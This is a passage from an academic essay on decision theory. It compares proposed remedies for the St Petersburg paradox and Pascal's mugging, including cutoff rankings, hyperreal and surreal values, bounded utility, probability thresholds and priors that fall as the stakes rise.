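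Goodsell proves that DTU is consistent if standard mathematics is, by constructing a ranking that satisfies the axioms. For each cutoff t, Goodsell counts every outcome above t as t and every outcome below −t as −t, then calculates the expectation. One option is at least as good as another if its expectation is at least as high for every cutoff from some point onwards. With a cutoff of 1,024, the St Petersburg gamble is worth 11 units and the game with doubled prizes is worth 20, and the doubled game stays ahead as the cutoff rises. For some pairs of options, the one with the higher expectation keeps changing as the cutoff rises, so Goodsell uses a more abstract method to rank them without breaking any axiom.

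The backup rule's main principle doesn't follow from these axioms. A gamble that pays n units with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of exactly 2, but at every cutoff it is worth slightly less than 2, so the constructed ranking places it below a sure 2 units. An agent can add full expected utility theory to DTU without contradiction. But Goodsell advises against it, because the natural argument for extending expected utility from finitely many outcomes to infinitely many relies on the countable principle that she has given up.

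If Lin follows DTU, she still sets off across town and turns back at the door, or pays $50 to avoid being told what she has won. Anyone who accepts DTU has to say that a reasonable person with unbounded utility behaves this way when infinitely many outcomes are possible.

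## What to do when neither option dominates

Suppose the agent will receive a St Petersburg prize whether or not she pays the mugger. Both options have infinite expected utility and neither dominates, but she still has to pay or refuse. She can treat both options as permissible, look for a finer measure of infinite value, or give up one of the assumptions that led to this result.

### Permitting either option

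On Tarsney's theory she may do either, although enough uncertainty about the rest of the world would oblige her to pay. But choices that are permissible one at a time can add up to a sure loss. Suppose she pays 1 unit for the mugger's promise. Before she finds out whether he will deliver, he offers to buy the promise back for half a unit. Neither half a unit for certain nor a 10^-20 chance of 10^30 units dominates the other, so she may sell. She then ends up half a unit worse off in every state than if she had refused at the start. If this happens 100 times, she loses 50 units.

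If the agent knows that the seller will offer to buy the promise back for half a unit and that she will accept, paying 1 unit for it amounts to throwing away half a unit. Refusing dominates paying, so her theory already forbids paying. But she could still lose half a unit if she doesn't expect the offer. To prevent this, she could refuse to complete any series of choices that does worse in every state than another series she could have chosen. What she may do then depends on her past, which is a small drawback compared with the freedom to refuse. Someone who found the same promise in the street may sell it for half a unit, but an agent who paid 1 unit for it may not, even though they face the same prospects.

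The loss can be larger for agents who also reject stochastic dominance. In Russell and Isaacs's story, Lin paid $50 to avoid being offered a $100 swap for her St Petersburg ticket. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that without stochastic dominance, an agent may pay any finite fee, even a million dollars, because she still has a gamble with infinite expected utility. Stochastic dominance would limit the fee to about $100.

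### Hyperreal values

An agent who wants a verdict can try to measure infinite expectations more finely. Toby Ord does this in *Evaluating the Infinite* with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal quantities but obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Ord represents each hyperreal with an endless sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number he calls ω, and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω.

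Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large. For every other set, either that set or the remaining positions must count as large, and these choices must be consistent with each other. Mathematicians call a complete collection of such choices a free ultrafilter.

Ord values an endless sum by the sequence of its running totals. For the St Petersburg gamble, he goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, adding what each contributes to the expectation. The running totals are

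0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …

The running total up to level n is log₂ n, rounded down. The gamble is therefore worth log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but far smaller than ω. If we call this value L, a 50% chance of playing is worth L/2, because it halves every running total.

| Gamble | Running total up to 1,024 units | Hyperreal value |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | 10 | L |
| Half chance of St Petersburg | 5 | L/2 |
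| St Petersburg with doubled prizes | 18 | 2L − 2 |
| Half chance of the doubled game | 9 | L − 1 |

These values break the ties in the mugging. If paying gives the agent a 10^-30 chance of the St Petersburg gamble and refusing gives her a 10^-40 chance, these chances are worth 10^-30 × L and 10^-40 × L. The first is larger by an infinite amount, so she should pay. If she receives the St Petersburg prize either way, paying is better by about 10^10 units.

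The numbers depend on several conventions. If Ord added up the contributions flip by flip instead of by utility level, the running totals would be 1, 2, 3, … and the same gamble would be worth ω. The order of adding could change what the agent does. Suppose she must choose between the St Petersburg gamble and a 10^-30 chance of a heaven worth ω. If she adds by utility level, the gamble is worth L, which is smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, so the chance of heaven is infinitely better. If she adds flip by flip, the gamble is 10^30 times as good as the chance of heaven.

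Ord also admits that he has no principled reason for using ω as the unit, and suggests that the choice may be like picking a particular platinum rod to define the metre. Some values also depend on the ultrafilter. In the alternating game, with results of 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, the running total of the expected value keeps switching between 1 and 0. The game is worth 1 on some ultrafilters and 0 on others, and nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter to determine which value is right. Ord prefers to accept only claims that hold on every ultrafilter. The agent can then say that a 10^-30 chance of the alternating game is worth no more than 10^-30 units, which is enough to compare it with the mugger's reward.

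On that approach, the hyperreals give exactly the same ranking as a cutoff rule that prefers the option whose running total eventually stays ahead. They also measure how much better one option is, but they don't help an agent choose between options whose running totals keep overtaking each other.

Doubling the prizes doesn't quite double the value, because each prize enters the sum later. The shortfall is 2 for the doubled game, and for a game with tripled prizes it is 3 or 6, depending on the ultrafilter. Ord hopes to make values proportional to both utilities and probabilities by first sorting the outcomes from worst to best, as Meacham does. The St Petersburg gamble itself stands in the way. After the first flip, the player either has 2 units or is about to play the doubled game. If each half chance counts for half, the gamble is worth 1 unit plus half the value of the doubled game. If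 the doubled game were worth exactly twice as much as the original, the original would be worth 1 unit more than itself. (This assumes that a game's value depends only on its prizes and their probabilities.)

These values also make a St Petersburg ticket exactly as good as a sure outcome worth L, which Russell and Isaacs's argument rules out. Ord's best guess is that the agent has to give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

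None of this helps her refuse the original offer. When every quantity is finite, hyperreal arithmetic gives the same answer as ordinary arithmetic, and accepting is better by 10^10 − 1 units. Ord grants that his theory lets tiny chances of vast goods outweigh everything else. He suspects the remedy is to limit how much morality can demand, so that an agent may sometimes choose a worse option. That suits a case where she would have to sacrifice a lot for other people, but it is less convincing when she would give up 1 unit for a reward of her own, since morality isn't demanding anything of her.

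### Surreal values and power series

Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, use John Conway's surreal numbers instead. These include all the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitesimal ones, and they also obey ordinary arithmetic. If an outcome is worth the infinite number ω, a half chance of it and a half chance of nothing is worth 0.5ω. Replacing nothing with 10,000 units raises the gamble's value to 0.5ω + 5,000, so the gamble is better, as dominance requires.

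Chen and Rubio prove that an agent's preferences among lotteries can be represented by surreal expected utilities if they are complete and transitive, and satisfy versions of the independence and continuity axioms that allow surreal probabilities. But the theory covers only finitely many states, so it can't be used to calculate a value for the St Petersburg gamble. An agent who treats a St Petersburg ticket as a single prize can value a half chance of it at half as much, but she has to assign the ticket's value herself.

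The theory was built for cases like Pascal's wager, in which one outcome is infinitely good. Wagering outright is worth more than letting a coin toss decide whether to wager, so Hájek's mixed strategies no longer tie with it. When several gods might exist, the best choice depends on how probable each one is. In one of Chen and Rubio's examples, Zeus rewards only his own followers, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists. A reward is worth the infinite value ω, going unrewarded by a god who exists is worth −ω, and an ordinary life without gods is worth 100. If the probabilities are 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, in the same order, atheism is better, because it is worth 0.3ω + 50 and following Zeus is worth 0.1ω + 50.

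This improves on treating every option as infinitely valuable. But as with Schlesinger's tie-break, the slightest difference in the chance of an infinite good outweighs any finite reward.

Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, start from an agent's preferences instead of her utilities and probabilities. Roughly, her preferences are coherent if no finite set of trades she accepts adds up to a loss. They show that she can always extend coherent preferences to every gamble, including unbounded ones. They also show that numbers such as 3/ε + 5, where ε is smaller than every positive real number, can represent complete coherent preferences over a suitably rich set of gambles.

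This result is about representing preferences, so it doesn't give the agent a new way to decide. If she starts with only the preferences that statewise dominance requires, she can coherently add a preference for paying the mugger or for refusing. If she also considers 10^-20 of a unit a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 unit when the mugger would deliver, coherence requires her to pay him. Any St Petersburg prize she will receive whether or not she pays doesn't affect the comparison, as on Colyvan's theory.

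The representation also has a drawback that Pedersen and Alexander's opening examples don't show. It preserves addition state by state, so it can't give equal value to the plain, heads and tails games discussed earlier, even though their prizes have identical probabilities. An agent who completes her preferences this way has to give up Stochasticism, and so loses part of the case for stochastic dominance.

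### Putting a ceiling on utility

The remaining remedies require the agent to refuse the gamble, but they do so by changing the agent. Capping her utility changes what she values, ignoring probabilities below a threshold changes how she decides, and assigning lower prior probabilities to higher stakes changes what she believes.

A ceiling works by making additional goods count for less and less. Suppose a gain of x units of good has a utility of

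10^6 × x / (x + 10^6).

If utility is bounded at a million, the first unit still counts for almost 1, but the mugger's 10^30 units add at most 10^-14 to the expected utility of paying, so the agent keeps her unit. The St Petersburg gamble also has a finite value, so the bound removes both the stalemate and the swamping. Bounded utility is orthodox in decision theory because, as Kosonen notes, the standard axioms of expected utility imply it.

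A ceiling on utility is harder to accept in ethics. In an example Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, an agent chooses between two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. The first creates a large number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates far more happy lives on heads and gives two people headaches on tails. Suppose the first option would create 10^19 lives, each worth 1 unit of good, which is enough to bring utility within 10^-7 of the ceiling. If a headache lowers utility by 10^-6, the agent must choose the first option, however many extra lives the second would create, because those lives can add at most 10^-7.

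Kosonen also shows that a bounded theory can conflict with what is better for each person when the good of a population is the sum of its members' well-being. Suppose we can either flip a single coin to decide whether a million people each receive 10 units or nothing, or give 9 units each to a random half of them. The coin gives everyone better prospects, a half chance of 10 units rather than 9. But on the scale above, the coin has an expected utility of about 450,000, while the alternative has an expected utility of about 820,000.

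A defender can reply that the ceiling may be much higher. With any ceiling below 10^20, the agent still refuses the mugger in the running example. If the ceiling is 10^19, with the formula changed to match, the trade between lives and headaches doesn't arise until there are about 10^44 lives. This makes the strange verdicts remote, but it also weakens the protection, because the agent would now pay a mugger who had a 10^-18 chance of delivering a large enough reward. *Tiny probabilities of great value* makes the same point about very high ceilings. The agent has to decide whether she minds the strange verdicts or the weaker protection more, and neither answer is comfortable if she values every life equally.

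### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg puzzle, thought that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. In the simplest version of this view, the agent ignores every outcome with a probability below some threshold, then maximises expected utility over the rest.

Proposed thresholds for ignoring small chances vary enormously. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he lets people choose their own threshold within reason. With any of these thresholds, the agent ignores the 10^-20 chance that the mugger will deliver, and refuses. The St Petersburg gamble becomes worth about 13 units with Buffon's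 threshold and 50 with Monton's.

A probability threshold is only useful if the agent has a sensible way to divide up outcomes. If she describes them in enough detail, down to the number of raindrops that hit the umbrella, the probability of each one falls below the threshold. She can avoid this by grouping outcomes with the same utility, or by ordering all outcomes from worst to best and ignoring those at the two ends.

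Kosonen raises a more basic problem, which is that the agent is as reckless as before just above the threshold. With Monton's threshold, she ignores a 10^-16 chance of any reward but gives up any sure benefit for a 10^-15 chance of a large enough one. One reply is that the threshold could be vague. That makes it less arbitrary, but some probabilities must still lie clearly above it, and a mugger can exploit those.

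Small probabilities can also combine into large ones. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance. If all the operators fire, the chance of saving everyone is over 99 per cent. But an operator who uses Buffon's threshold ignores her own chance and avoids the cost of firing, and if they all do this, the asteroid hits. The operators could instead consider their chance of success as a group. Then whether one of them should fire depends on how many others face the same choice, even if those others are far away and nothing she does affects them.

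The agent can also lose money. In another of Kosonen's examples, ticket A pays a fortune if she guesses all seven lottery numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize if she guesses at least five. She holds B, and if it wins, she can exchange it for A before learning whether she guessed the other two numbers. Kosonen uses the case against agents who ignore whatever they know won't happen, but it also works against a threshold. At the start, the chance of guessing all seven numbers is below the threshold, so she considers A worthless. After five correct guesses, the chance of the last two is above it, so she prefers A. She therefore pays at the start to prevent an exchange that she could simply decline later. A defender of thresholds can reply that the problem isn't unique to them, since agents who value every St Petersburg ticket above any prize have similar trouble. But a threshold causes trouble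 even in an ordinary lottery, without the infinitely many outcomes that the St Petersburg case requires.

### Making probabilities fall as the stakes rise

The agent can instead adopt a prior (her probabilities before she considers the evidence) that assigns lower probabilities to larger rewards. Hanson's proposal offers one reason to do so. Suppose her prior for a reward of V units is 0.1/V. The mugger's promise of 10^30 units then has a prior probability of 10^-31, which makes it worth 0.1 units in expectation. Any other reward he names is worth the same, so paying him 1 unit always has an expected value of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 units.

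This is enough to defeat a single promise of a fixed size, but it isn't enough to avoid a stalemate. If she gives a probability of 0.1/2^n to a reward of 2^n units for every n, each reward contributes 0.1 to the expectation, and the total is infinite. Her cautious prior has given her a 1 in 10 chance of a St Petersburg gamble. The probabilities must fall somewhat faster than the stakes rise, which de Blanc's theorem rules out for agents who meet its conditions. (Assigning probability zero to the St Petersburg gamble removes that gamble, but as Kosonen notes, it does nothing about the mugger's finite promise.)

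The usual objection is that an agent should base her beliefs on evidence, and disliking what a belief would make her do isn't evidence against it. One reply is that arguments for the standard rules of probability also appeal to bad bets. They show that someone who breaks the rules will accept bets that are sure to lose money. Kosonen answers that the losses in those arguments are a symptom of inconsistent beliefs, and it is hard to see what is inconsistent about giving the St Petersburg gamble a small probability.

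A better reply is that every agent needs some starting assumptions. Without a prior that favours simple patterns, the agent could learn nothing about the next toss from 99 heads in a row. She may therefore have to choose a prior partly for its usefulness, and a prior that protects her from muggers is useful. But many priors would let her learn from experience, so the need for some prior doesn't show that she should have the one that protects her from muggers.

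Her choice of prior also affects how she responds to new evidence. Suppose the mugger does something 100 times as likely if he can deliver the reward as if he can't. With a prior of 0.1/V, the probability rises from 10^-31 to about 10^-29, and paying is now worth about 9 units, so a fairly good magic trick would persuade her to pay. With a prior of 1/V², she would need evidence of at least 10^30 to 1 before paying, but she would also demand that much evidence from someone who had found a real way to help that many people.
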